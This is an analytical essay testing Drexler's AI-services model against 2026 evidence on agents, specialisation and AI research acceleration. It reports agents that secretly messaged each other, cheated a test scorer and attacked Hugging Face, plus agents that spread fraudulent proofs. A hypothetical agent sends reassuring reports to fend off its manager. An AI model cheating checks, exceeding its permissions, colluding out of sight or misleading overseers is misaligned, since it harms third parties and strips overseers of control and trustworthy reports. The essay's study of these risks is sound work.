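A much larger case arose by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test their ability to exploit security flaws in software. Each had its own task, a budget and instructions to use one particular flaw, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR concluded that their main aim was to learn how the test was scored so that they could pass by cheating.

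The agents organised themselves roughly. Some assigned work, and others specialised in parts of the attack or risked failing their own task to collect information for the group. They also quarrelled, ignored requests to wait, and sometimes mistook one another's identity. One gave the others about forty seconds to veto a proposal and then went ahead. Drexler's structural point holds up well, since the agents behaved little like a single mind with one utility function, but their lack of unity did not protect Hugging Face.

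The incident also poses a problem for the argument from bounded tasks. Sotala (2020), writing on the AI Alignment Forum, defines services broadly enough to include even an agent trained by trial and error, if its work comes in separate episodes. These agents were performing services on that definition, since each had one problem to solve and a limited budget. They still gathered passwords, computing resources and allies, much as Bostrom's theory of convergent instrumental goals would predict. Drexler could fairly answer that the limits existed mainly in the instructions. METR found that the actual scoring did not check how an agent had obtained its answer, so there was no penalty for a break-in. The agents wrongly believed there was such a check and spent most of their effort trying to get around it.

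METR also found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined anyway because they thought it would help the group, though at least one refused. Knowing what people would disapprove of therefore did not reliably stop the agents. In Drexler's design, a separate approval model could block a plan whether or not the planner accepted its advice. OpenAI had switched off the separate filters that normally look for hacking in its public model, because the test was about hacking. METR thinks those filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

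In a short summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, adds that the agents were mostly trying to fool the automated scorer and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans. The investigators had six days at OpenAI, which set the questions and dates they could cover and could redact what they published. They relied on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and those agents ran on one of the two models involved in the attack. The main figures are probably about right, but the account of the agents' motives deserves more caution.

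It is also unclear how much the agents led one another to cheat. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent was unlikely to find the messages unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments are better evidence that exposure causes cheating, because the researcher controlled what each agent saw.

### Which of Drexler's conditions held?

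Neither case involved superintelligent oracles, but both can be compared with the conditions that Drexler expected to prevent collusion.

| Condition that should prevent collusion | Vaid's experiments | The July 2026 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Many systems | Yes, up to 256 in a network | Yes, about 1,200 |
| One defector can ruin the scheme | No, though early warnings helped | No sign of it |
| Different systems with opposing objectives | Mostly no, one model in 14 of the 17 experiments | No, about 95 per cent were copies of one model |
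| One-off decisions that others cannot see | No, agents saw each other's work | No, they shared messages for days |
| Little common knowledge | Mostly no, agents had the same rules and often the same file | No, they shared plans and discoveries |

Drexler can therefore reply that these were mostly groups of near-identical systems with a shared memory, where he would have expected trouble. Some of Vaid's results support him directly. In one experiment, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, against 32 per cent of agents whose first problem had an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent, so removing most of the memory removed most of the effect. Using a different model also helped, at least when that model was Claude Opus 5.5. When agents saw one unlabelled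 cheat among the work of six colleagues, two warnings cut the number that cheated from 61 out of 80 to 2.

The condition about defectors is harder to meet than it sounds. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found a gap in the automatic checker. The system saved every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent proofs. The swarm soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. Vaid notes that some agents reported the cheating to the others but lacked the tools to stop it from spreading. A critic has to be able to stop a bad answer from being accepted, or at least reach someone who can.

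Drexler also wrote that the conditions favouring collusion were "neither necessary nor desirable". They may not be necessary, but developers clearly find some of them desirable. Copies of the best available model are more capable than a mixture of weaker ones, and agents get more done if they can build on each other's work. Keeping systems different and limiting their memory now looks like a precaution that reduces performance, so competing companies will be tempted to skip it.

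The July agents also pose a difficulty for Drexler's argument, because they got round the isolation he recommends, which OpenAI had tried to provide. His assumption that developers can control what reaches each system is reasonable for a translator that takes in text and returns text. It is much less safe for an agent that needs software tools and a network connection to do its job, and that is skilled at finding holes in computer systems. Better engineering would have closed this hole, but anyone arguing that superintelligent systems can be kept safe has to assume that those systems will be good at finding others.

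### The risks Drexler admits

Drexler's report has a section titled "The AI-services model brings ample risks". The first risk he lists is that people could use services to build the dangerous general agents that services were meant to make unnecessary. He thought somebody would probably build such an agent unless others actively prevented it, since so many people want to. He hoped that powerful services would come first, and that people could use them to design safer agents and monitor the dangerous ones.

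Services would also help people who mean harm, because a service that designs useful molecules or finds flaws in software can be used by whoever controls it. Drexler expected AI to help with detection and defence, but did not claim that defence would win. He treated disruption of jobs, privacy and military security separately, since the people causing it may have legitimate purposes. Political and legal institutions would have to settle the resulting conflicts, and he offered no technical solution.

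Other services could harm the people who enjoy them. Drexler mentions XiaoIce, a chatbot that its developers trained to form supportive emotional relationships with users while making conversations as long as possible. An approval model might rate such a product highly because its users approve of it, at least while they are talking to it. He calls the questions this raises "potentially intractable".

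He is especially worried about systems with an open-ended instruction to make money. Suppose someone trained a system to maximise the flow of money into certain bank accounts, and gave it full access to the internet and other AI services. It could bet that a company's shares would fall and then spread false news about the company, or crash a power grid. Each service it used might do a bounded task, such as writing an article or placing a trade, without any information about its purpose.

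The last risk on the list is that connected services might begin to behave like an agent even though nobody designed them to. Drexler did not know which arrangements would avoid this, and asked for research on how to engineer stable systems and how agents might emerge from them. The July agents are the clearest example so far. OpenAI gave them separate tasks and no common project, and within three days they had coordinators, a division of labour and a target outside the company.

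## Would people build general agents anyway?

If general agents can do valuable things that services cannot, somebody will probably build them whatever Drexler advises. His 2019 report addresses this in a section titled "AGI agents offer no compelling value". Several early readers admired the report but did not believe that claim.

### Drexler's case

Drexler considers two arguments that general agents are unavoidable. The first is that AI able to improve itself would become such an agent more or less on its own. He has already answered this by arguing that research automation can be spread across many systems. The second is that a general agent would be too useful to resist. He replies that people value AI for what it does, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or caring for a patient, and that no single job needs every ability at once. When customers need new abilities, they can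 get them from services that build other services. Drexler expects scientific curiosity and the old dream of a humanlike machine to keep some people working on general agents. But he thinks military competition, commercial competition and the wish to improve human welfare are stronger motives, and that none of them in itself requires such an agent.

He also argues, as he did about self-improving machines, that a general agent only looks simpler than a pool of services. The agent needs the same parts, and engineers can test the pool's parts one at a time.

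The argument shows that a general agent would have no ability that a complete pool of services lacked. But buyers often choose between products that do the same things, and a general agent could be cheaper, faster or more convenient.

### Do unified systems perform better?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised Drexler's report when it came out, expected general agents to perform better than collections of separate services. Engineers used to build vision and translation systems from separately designed parts, but they got better results by training one network "end to end", adjusting the whole system at once to improve the final output. Shah expected the same to happen with broader tasks.

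Drexler replies that it is unclear what end-to-end training would mean for a system meant to do everything. A translation system has one kind of output to improve, while a system that also drives, converses and does AI research has many. Separate parts can also learn from a wider range of experience. A system trained only on roads will rarely see a child chase a ball, but a component also trained on playgrounds will have seen it often.

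Shah later restated his view to allow for both kinds of system. He argued that a unified system will do better than a structured one, built from parts, on cases like those it trained on if it has enough data, computing power and model size. Otherwise the structured system will do better. Harder tasks require more of all three before the unified system pulls ahead, so at any given time structured systems would handle the hardest jobs, while unified systems took over jobs that structured systems had handled a few years earlier. If Shah is right, Drexler could be correct that structured systems will come first but wrong to expect them to last.

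Some tasks are hard to divide, which is another reason to expect unified systems to win. In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo uses the writing of his own critique as an example. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and it kept changing as he wrote, so he could not see how to split the work between a service that understood ideas and one that wrote essays. Ngo accepts that an advanced AI might have modules, but he objects to requiring that humans specify or understand what each one does, because neural networks often find better internal divisions than engineers can.

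This leads Ngo to a dilemma. A very powerful service is hard to make safe, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Drexler would answer that most specialised fields depend little on one another, so separate services can handle them with little loss. Chemistry and accounting do depend little on each other, but Ngo points out that people use most of the same mental faculties for almost everything they do. If many services need the same faculties, building those faculties once may take less work than building them separately for each service.

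*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared single agents with teams of agents on questions that required combining several facts. It gave both the same budget of "thinking tokens", the pieces of text that a language model produces while reasoning. Across three families of models, single agents matched or beat five kinds of team, except when the single agent had too much trouble using the information it was given. Much of the advantage that earlier studies found for teams seems to have come from letting the teams use more computation.

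*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared a single agent with a pair, one planning and the other carrying out the plan, on 729 tasks in business software. In one comparison the single agent succeeded on 78.7 per cent of tasks and the pair on 78.8 per cent, but the single agent cost less. A separate planner gave weaker models a modest advantage that shrank as the models improved, which is close to what Shah predicted.

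*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) found that on tasks that needed many software tools, a coordinator and a few specialists, all small models, could beat a much larger model working alone. This supports Drexler's view that specialisation can be efficient. However, performance depended mainly on the coordinator, and letting the specialists reason more helped little or made results worse. If this holds more widely, developers will have most reason to make the coordinator powerful, and it is also the component with the broadest view of the job.

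These tests measured performance, while much of Drexler's case for dividing work is about safety. The planner and executor in the business study used the same model and tools, so separating them did not restrict either one. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) concludes that dividing work makes most sense when the parts really differ, for instance in their permissions, owners or independently verifiable expertise. The review also warns that a team can make it harder to tell which component made an important choice, which weakens Drexler's argument that structure makes a system easier to inspect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives engineering reasons for using a team, including that a second agent can check the first one's result or derive it again independently. A company might pay for such checks, as it pays for an auditor, even though they would rarely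 speed up its work.

### Tools and agents

The debate over whether people would settle for something less than an agent predates Drexler's report. Around 2011, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell proposed that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. A "tool" in his sense calculates which action would score best and shows the user the answer, while an agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. If calculation and action are separate steps in the software, developers can leave out the action.

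Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of superintelligent AI, replied that most software acts without human approval. Computers rearrange their memory and cars apply stability control without it, because consulting a human would be more trouble than it was worth. Yudkowsky also thought that displaying a plan was less safe than it sounded. If a system proposes a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, a human can't check the prediction by reading the sequence. Telling the system to make its plans understandable creates a new problem, because it may search for explanations that people find convincing.

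Drexler has a partial answer to that last point. Developers can score advice by how well things would go if the client followed it, so that making the client more likely to follow it doesn't raise the system's score. He admits that competition might still favour advisers that tell people what they like to hear.

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will beat tools both commercially and intellectually. Part of the commercial argument is that people slow automated systems down, whether by checking automated trades or by carrying out steps in partly automated research. People may also stop being useful as checkers. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves, but later players mostly chose among the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, human errors increasingly decided who won, and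 some were as trivial as clicking the wrong thing.

Branwen's other argument is that a system learns better if it can choose its own data. Suppose a system has to find the melting point of a new alloy, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and each test shows only whether a sample melted at one temperature. With random temperatures, it needs roughly a thousand tests to get within about a degree. If it can choose the temperatures, it can start at 500, see which half of the range contains the melting point, and keep halving, which takes only ten tests because 2^10 is 1,024. For problems like this one, the number of tests needed to reach an error of ε grows in proportion to 1/ε with random data, but only in proportion to log(1/ε) when the system chooses the tests.

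A system gains the same advantage when it chooses how long to think, what to look up or which part of an image to examine. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo reached professional level by learning from records of human games, but became superhuman by playing against itself. Branwen adds a simple proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always choose only to report its answer, so it can match any tool and will do better whenever acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough experience to know when acting is useless. Branwen also concedes that agents are harder to build and can take much more computing to train.

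*Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar conclusion more directly. If someone asks a tool AI for the best way to use their available resources, those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let it act.

These are good arguments against restricting AI to giving answers, but Drexler's services are allowed to act. The system that tests the alloy chooses its own experiments and has nothing left to do after the tenth. Branwen uses "agent" for any system that chooses actions, even if it only chooses what to compute next. Drexler objects to a system with broad abilities and a goal that never ends, and neither the halving method nor the proof shows that anyone needs one.

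The distinction is less reassuring for larger tasks. A system that chooses its own experiments to cure a disease might need money, laboratory time and people's cooperation for years. The more freedom it has in how it uses these, the better it may do, and the more it could gain by acquiring power early. Branwen's argument therefore implies that people will want to give systems longer tasks with fewer interruptions, even if nobody assigns an endless one.

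Yudkowsky and Nate Soares extend the argument in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They contend that engineers cannot keep AI docile just by wanting it to be, because training a system to be more effective also tends to make it more driven. They add that companies are trying to build agents because their customers want them. The point about customer demand is hard to dispute, but the claim about training is more contestable, since a system could be persistent within a task without having any aim beyond it.

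### Common sense and how to train it

Scott Alexander, who wrote the story about the automated battery company, also reviewed Drexler's report in *Book Review* (2019). He found the idea of a world of superintelligent services convincing enough to wonder why he had not thought of it himself, but he was unsure that services could handle every task. A service that plans defences against nuclear attack, for example, would have few past cases to learn from. People manage such tasks with common sense built up from thousands of unrelated subjects.

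According to Alexander, Drexler agrees that some tasks will need a broad model of the world and the ability to learn on the fly, perhaps using designs that did not yet exist. He says such a system would still provide a service and would not have to be an agent. This answer is reasonable because a system can know about many subjects without having a long-term goal. A language model, for example, can discuss both gardening and ballistics and still stop when it has answered the question.

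How developers would produce common sense is less clear. Alexander suggests that AI systems might learn it by practising in simulated worlds, much as AlphaGo practised Go. This would resemble human evolution and might produce drives like those of living creatures. If agents were easier to "evolve" than services, they could arrive first, perhaps without their designers recognising them as agents. Ngo expects something similar, because humans, the only example of general intelligence so far, became intelligent by interacting with the world in a fairly unconstrained way. He thinks agents trained like this would not be bounded in the way Drexler predicts, even if people used them as services.

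Drexler accepts that humanlike learning may be essential to general intelligence. He argues that curiosity and imagination during training can produce skills without producing life goals, and that developers could then apply those skills to bounded tasks. His argument explains why training need not produce long-term goals, but it doesn't rule them out, so developers would still need a way to detect them. As Shah pointed out, a system could learn what it needed for a harmful plan by reading about each subject, without making a failed attempt that would alert anyone.

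Drexler proposes a fallback in case the only general learner people can build is untrustworthy. Developers would return to a saved copy from before the trouble began and retrain it in different ways. They would then make the resulting systems compete to write the shortest practical program that could still learn a wide range of test tasks, such as translation, robot control and theorem proving. Because length counts against a program, it would have little room for geography, history or plans involving people. A program can learn Go, for example, without containing the information that Go is a game. Developers could later train copies of the winning program with only the data needed for each job.

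The proposal has the advantage that nobody needs to understand how the untrustworthy systems work inside. But those systems must compete with each other rather than cooperate against the developers, so the proposal depends on the same conditions as Drexler's argument about collusion.

Alexander also asks whether thinking can be separated from agency, since looking at something involves choosing where to look. The alloy example suggests that choosing data does not by itself require a lasting goal. But Alexander thinks that a system that only makes suggestions would be less effective than Bostrom's kind of agent, and that people would therefore feel pressure to build the agent eventually. He says he does not understand why Drexler disagrees.

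### Running a company for a year

Suppose a bicycle manufacturer wants AI to run its business for a year with $10 million to spend. It could combine several AI services. One forecasts demand for the next quarter. Another turns a request for a lighter frame into a specification, generates designs and tests them in simulation. Others order parts, set prices and schedule factory work. Every quarter, a planning service lists options with their costs and risks, and a human manager chooses one. A checking service from a different supplier reviews the orders.

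Alternatively, the company could give one agent access to its bank account, its suppliers and its factory schedule, and tell it to make the business worth as much as possible by 31 December. The agent could use the same forecasting and design software as the services, and run on the same model.

In March, the company's main supplier of gears announces a price rise of 20 per cent.

| | A set of services | One agent |
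|---|---|---|
| Response to the price rise | The planning service offers options and the manager chooses one after two days | The agent signs a new contract within the hour |
| Who pursues the aim for the year | The manager | The agent |
| Value of extra money or access | Little, once each task is finished | Considerable, until December |
| How people stop it | They do not request the next task | They interrupt a plan that is already under way |

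The agent might also buy up the remaining gears to keep them from rival companies. If it predicted that a worried manager would interfere and reduce the company's value, it might send the manager reassuring reports. Both actions would serve a goal that lasts until December, but they wouldn't help a service that only had to place one order. The two arrangements need the same business skills but differ in who holds the goal from one task to the next and whether anyone reviews the work between tasks.

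This also makes it easy to turn the services into an agent. The company could connect the planning service directly to the services that order parts and schedule work, and stop asking the manager. Shah and his readers discussed a simpler version, in which one service thinks for an hour and writes a plan, and another carries out the next step, so that two services with short tasks can together pursue a long one. Shah thought this was still safer than a general agent, since people could read the plan before anything happened. The objection was that someone in a hurry wouldn't read it. A service that stops after an hour can still write a plan that involves deceiving anyone who might object.

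Ngo expects companies to move in this direction. He argues that a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can no longer improve on the AI's advice. The separate systems may then merge into one with an open-ended goal, such as maximising shareholder value. He reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. Ngo is also concerned about the service that coordinates all the others, because it would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to follow complicated plans for a long time. He guesses that Drexler would divide the coordinator into bounded services as well, in which case they disagree about how well the divided version would perform. The 2026 finding that a team's performance depends mainly on its coordinator makes Ngo's concern more serious.

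The manufacturer might choose the agent even though it has no additional skills, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose there are 50 urgent decisions in the year, the manager takes two days over each, and every day of delay costs $10,000. The agent would save the company $1 million. Suppose also that there is a 1 per cent chance that the agent does something disastrous, which would cost the company $50 million and everyone else $100 million. The company's expected loss is $500,000, which is less than the saving, so the agent looks like a good purchase. But the total expected loss, including other people's, is $1.5 million, which is more than the saving.

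A general agent can therefore be valuable to its buyer and still do more harm than good overall. Drexler's claim that agents offer no compelling value is much more convincing as a claim about what AI could do for people than as a prediction of what companies will buy.

### Preparing defences in advance

Drexler expected somebody to build a general agent unless others prevented it, so he wanted people to use superintelligent services to prepare first.

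Drexler's preparation would begin with AI systems designing attacks and defences against each other. The simulations would favour the attackers, and the defenders would get far more resources than any real attacker was likely to have. People would put the successful defences in place before they were needed. Continuous surveillance would provide estimates of the most that any untrusted group could physically do, and security forces would act if that capability became dangerous. Drexler argues that agents with values very different from ours could then exist without being able to take over, and that nobody would first have to give a single all-powerful agent the right values.

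Drexler supports this with Bostrom's definition of a "superpower" as an ability that substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of the world. Under that definition, an agent does not have superpowers simply because it is superintelligent. If the rest of the world already has superintelligent services for strategy, research and computer security, a new agent may have no decisive advantage in any of them.

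Critics questioned whether there would be time for all this preparation. If services can do almost anything, they can help someone build a general agent, or someone can connect a planner to other services as the bicycle company did. Anyone who thinks an agent could win them power before the defences are ready has a strong reason to hurry, even if services will eventually be just as useful.

Drexler gives a reason to expect a delay, since general agents would need conceptual breakthroughs and services would not. Shah thought planning over long periods might be one of the last abilities to develop. Neither point is very reassuring in late 2026. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July sustained the effort for days, and they came from ordinary AI development. They were far from being able to take over the world, but they make it harder to argue that sustained planning requires some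 distant discovery.

The time available also depends on how many groups could build a dangerous agent. Suppose each group has a 2 per cent chance of doing so in any month, independently of the others. With one group, the chance of getting through a year without such an agent is 0.98^12, or about 78 per cent. With twenty groups, it is 0.98^240, or less than 1 per cent.

Drexler expects AI ability to be widely distributed, which would let many different systems check one another but would also let more people build a dangerous agent. He also acknowledges that rapidly accelerating progress could leave one group far ahead. That group might have more time to prepare, but it could also have the kind of advantage that Bostrom calls a superpower. Whoever ran the surveillance would also be very powerful. Drexler says his proposal raises questions about law and constitutional order that he does not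 try to settle.

Ngo does not think people should rely on global coordination to stop anyone from building unbounded agents. He expects such agents to overtake services eventually, and argues that technical researchers should concentrate on them. He reasons that reducing a 50 per cent risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, while reducing a 5 per cent risk by nine tenths removes only 4.5. The figures are illustrative, and Ngo says he is less confident of this conclusion than of his others. His argument gives little weight to work on services that would make agents less tempting to build or easier to contain.

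*Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* points out in Drexler's defence that if people learn how to build trustworthy general AI, they can probably use the same methods to build untrustworthy agents, whether or not the trustworthy version was made from tools. The danger that somebody will build such agents therefore applies to any work on trustworthy general AI, not just to work on services. Drexler has since written that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated".

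### Could the services model be wrong?

Ngo complains that Drexler has replaced a fuzzy notion of AGI with a fuzzy notion of a service. The report gives him some grounds, because Drexler counts useful general agents as services. Drexler also says that anyone who thinks an AGI agent could provide something beyond the services has either misunderstood the model or rejected it. If a company built one agent that could do everything, Drexler could describe it as a very broad service. Used this way, the model is a way of classifying AI systems, and no system anyone built could prove it wrong.

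Requiring a service to be bounded does not guarantee that it is safe, because the bicycle company's agent also has a deadline and could still gain from seeking power before then. Drexler himself says there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

Some of the model's other claims could also turn out to be false. If somebody built a superhuman general agent before broad superhuman services existed, Drexler would be wrong about which comes first, although he could still say that services "readily could" have come first. He also claims that dividing work among services sacrifices neither efficiency nor generality. The 2026 comparisons on the whole count against the efficiency claim for reasoning and business tasks, though less so for work that needs many tools. Finally, he claims that systems with bounded tasks have no reason to seek power, but the July agents showed that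 this claim is unreliable when the bounds exist mainly in the instructions.

Ngo concludes that Drexler's model may describe the early steps toward AGI well but is a worse guide to the period that worries him most. He values it more as a research agenda than as a forecast. That judgement fits the parts of the report that have held up best. Even if joining everything into one agent is cheaper, the bicycle company would still be easier to correct if a person had to approve each new plan.

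## Does AI in 2026 look like services or like agents?

Drexler's 2019 report implies at least three predictions that we can check, though he did not present it as a list of predictions. He expected AI to automate much of AI research before anyone built a general agent. He also expected specialised systems to provide most of the value that people get from AI, and general agents to add little to what a good pool of services could do. Drexler was writing before most of the products that people now call AI existed. OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after his report came out.

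Companies now use the word "agent" more loosely than Drexler did, for almost any AI system that works through several steps with software tools. A coding agent that spends an afternoon fixing a bug has broad abilities, but its goal ends once it has fixed the bug. Drexler's general agent has both broad abilities and open-ended goals. Some of his expectations look right or wrong depending on whether the broad abilities or the open-ended goals matter.

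### How much AI research has AI automated?

OpenAI measures how well its coding agents do its own research work, and published new results in November in *Research acceleration* (2026). The company estimates how long a person would need for each assignment, and how often agents finish it without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these rates:

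| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

At these success rates, people still have to step in during most projects. Suppose a project consists of five tasks of two to four hours each, and success on one does not affect the others. Agents would have finished the whole project alone about 0.06 per cent of the time in March (0.23^5) and about 2 per cent of the time in October (0.46^5). At 90 per cent per task, they would finish it 59 per cent of the time. Agents can therefore remain unable to complete whole projects for a long time and then become able to do so quite quickly.

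Success rates also vary widely around the averages. OpenAI put success at 79 per cent for monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent for writing the software that runs a finished model for its users. The agents therefore cover some regions of Drexler's task-space well and leave gaps in others, even within one profession. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI still describes humans as central to AI development.

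These rates don't show whether AI as a whole is improving faster. METR, the evaluator that investigated the July incident, looked into that question at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data, computing and staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. Growth in computing power did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to help from AI. On these estimates, the pace without that help would be about 1.2 times the previous one.

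The doubling is uncertain. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which are the easiest to automate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* also reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore can't check that evidence.

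Anthropic's figures for code look more dramatic. *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in the lines of code each of the company's engineers contributes per day, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Even a real eightfold gain in coding speed could only double the pace of progress. If coding took 57 per cent of the time in a research project and nothing else sped up, the project would take about half as long (0.43 + 0.57/8 ≈ 0.5).

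Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and that AI must be a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, judged from its results that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold by 15 July, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

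METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. One estimated doubling with such a wide range is weak support for that conclusion, and Mowshowitz allows that bottlenecks could still appear. But it is informative that the acceleration was larger than expected. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the July incident, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30 per cent this year. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has responded to the acceleration by asking AI companies to slow down voluntarily and calling for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

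Drexler was right about how recursive improvement would happen. In 2023 he said that strong recursive improvement in basic research had not yet occurred. It now seems to be starting, and it runs through thousands of separate research tasks connected by people rather than through a single machine rewriting itself.

Drexler's prediction that research automation would come before superhuman agents with open-ended goals is harder to judge. Nobody has built such an agent, so in that sense research automation did come first. But the systems doing the research are themselves agents with broad abilities, and people can use the same models for almost anything else. Drexler hoped people would have powerful services for a while before anyone could build a dangerous agent, which would give them time to prepare defences. That period now looks short and may already be over.

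### Foundation models

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argued that Drexler's report had missed the most important fact about how companies would build AI services. He read the report as describing a world where developers train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy, using as little computing power as the task allows. They would work up from the tasks that were cheapest to automate to the most expensive, so automation would spread gradually. Barnett conceded that Drexler might not have meant to describe such a world.

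Training every model from scratch makes sense when training takes little computation, but it is extremely wasteful when adequate performance takes something like 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers instead train one foundation model on very broad data, then adapt it to each task with a small amount of further training. Barnett illustrated the difference with invented costs. If every model is trained from scratch, automating each task costs $1 trillion. If developers share a foundation model, it costs $999 billion to train and another $1 billion to adapt to each task.

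| Number of tasks automated | A new model for each task | One adapted foundation model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion |

Automating the first task costs the same with or without a foundation model, but with one, automating the second costs a thousandth as much as the first. An economy could therefore go from automating almost nothing to automating almost everything in a short time. Barnett added that the change need not be completely sudden, because each generation of models is more general than the last. He guessed that going from models that can automate a few valuable tasks to ones that can automate nearly all of them would take between 100,000 and 10 billion times more training computation.

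The high fixed cost also means that only a few companies can compete. Barnett thought a company whose models used a hundredth of the leader's computing power would have almost no customers. Drexler's model does not rule out such a concentrated market, but a reader of the 2019 report would more easily imagine one with many specialist suppliers.

Barnett still expected some specialisation, because a large general model costs more to run than a small one. A company that only needs translation could adapt a general model and then compress it until it was just good enough to translate. A chief executive's job might benefit so much from general ability that compressing the model would not be worth the savings. On this view, specialised models would remain useful where a narrow job is repeated often enough to justify making a small model for it.

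Drexler had largely accepted the point about general models in his 2023 review, but he drew a different lesson, that general abilities make it easier to produce systems for particular roles. This fits Barnett's argument well, and the two disagree mainly about emphasis. Drexler focuses on the many services, while Barnett focuses on the few models they come from.

### The case for specialists

Some researchers still expect specialised systems to beat general ones. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that even humans are specialists, who feel general only because they don't notice the problems they are bad at. For example, Magnus Carlsen is perhaps the best human chess player ever, but he plays far worse than an ordinary chess program. The group, which includes the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, proposes judging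 AI by how quickly it learns new skills that people find useful. Drexler similarly judges whether a pool of services is comprehensive by whether it can build any service it lacks.

Goldfeder and colleagues base part of their argument on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method is best for every possible problem, so a method gains on some problems only by fitting them better than others. A system with limited resources also does worse on each task if it spreads those resources over more tasks. Training on several tasks at once can hurt performance too, when an adjustment that helps one task harms another. The researchers therefore doubt that a system built both to predict the shapes of proteins and to fold laundry would match a specialist at either. AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress in predicting those shapes, was designed only for that task.

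The theorem is less of an obstacle to foundation models than it sounds. It covers every possible problem, including countless patternless ones that nobody would care about, while the tasks people pay for have a lot in common. A contract, a medical letter and a computer program all draw on language and on knowledge of what people want. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure like this, and that a general model could match a specialist if it sent different tasks to different parts of itself. Given that, a general model's success isn't evidence against specialisation, because the model may contain specialised parts.

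*Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a market of specialised models, which is much closer to Drexler's original picture. "Judge" models would assess thousands of existing models for accuracy, knowledge of the law or freedom from bias, for example, and a "router" would send each request to the most suitable one. A legal question might go to a model trained on recent cases, and simple arithmetic to a very cheap model. Specialised models should be easier to improve, because testers have fewer kinds of input to check and a repair to the legal model cannot damage the medical one.

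The proposal also acknowledges that most users choose one language model for everything because it is easier, even though another model would often answer a particular question better. Good specialists then struggle to find customers, which counts against Drexler's forecast. Most of the people behind the proposal work at Martian, which develops such routers, so they have good reason to notice demand for specialists if it exists.

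Drexler's second expectation therefore fails for much of the work people do with language, where general models are the usual choice. It holds up better elsewhere. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler observed in mid-2025 that the strongest models for computer vision, speech recognition and robot control had at most about two billion parameters, while the strongest general models had hundreds of billions or more. Neither side has measured what share of AI's total value comes from each kind of system.

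### What Drexler conceded about agents

Drexler reviewed his report section by section in 2023, and some of his comments on agents weakened his own case. He had argued that a general agent seems simple but needs all the same parts as a pool of services. However, a single language model can acquire very broad abilities without anyone designing the parts, which Drexler said undercut his argument "significantly (but not decisively)". He had also claimed that general agents offer no compelling value. In the review, he said that language models might make such agents easier to develop than he had thought, but he still believed that services made them less valuable.

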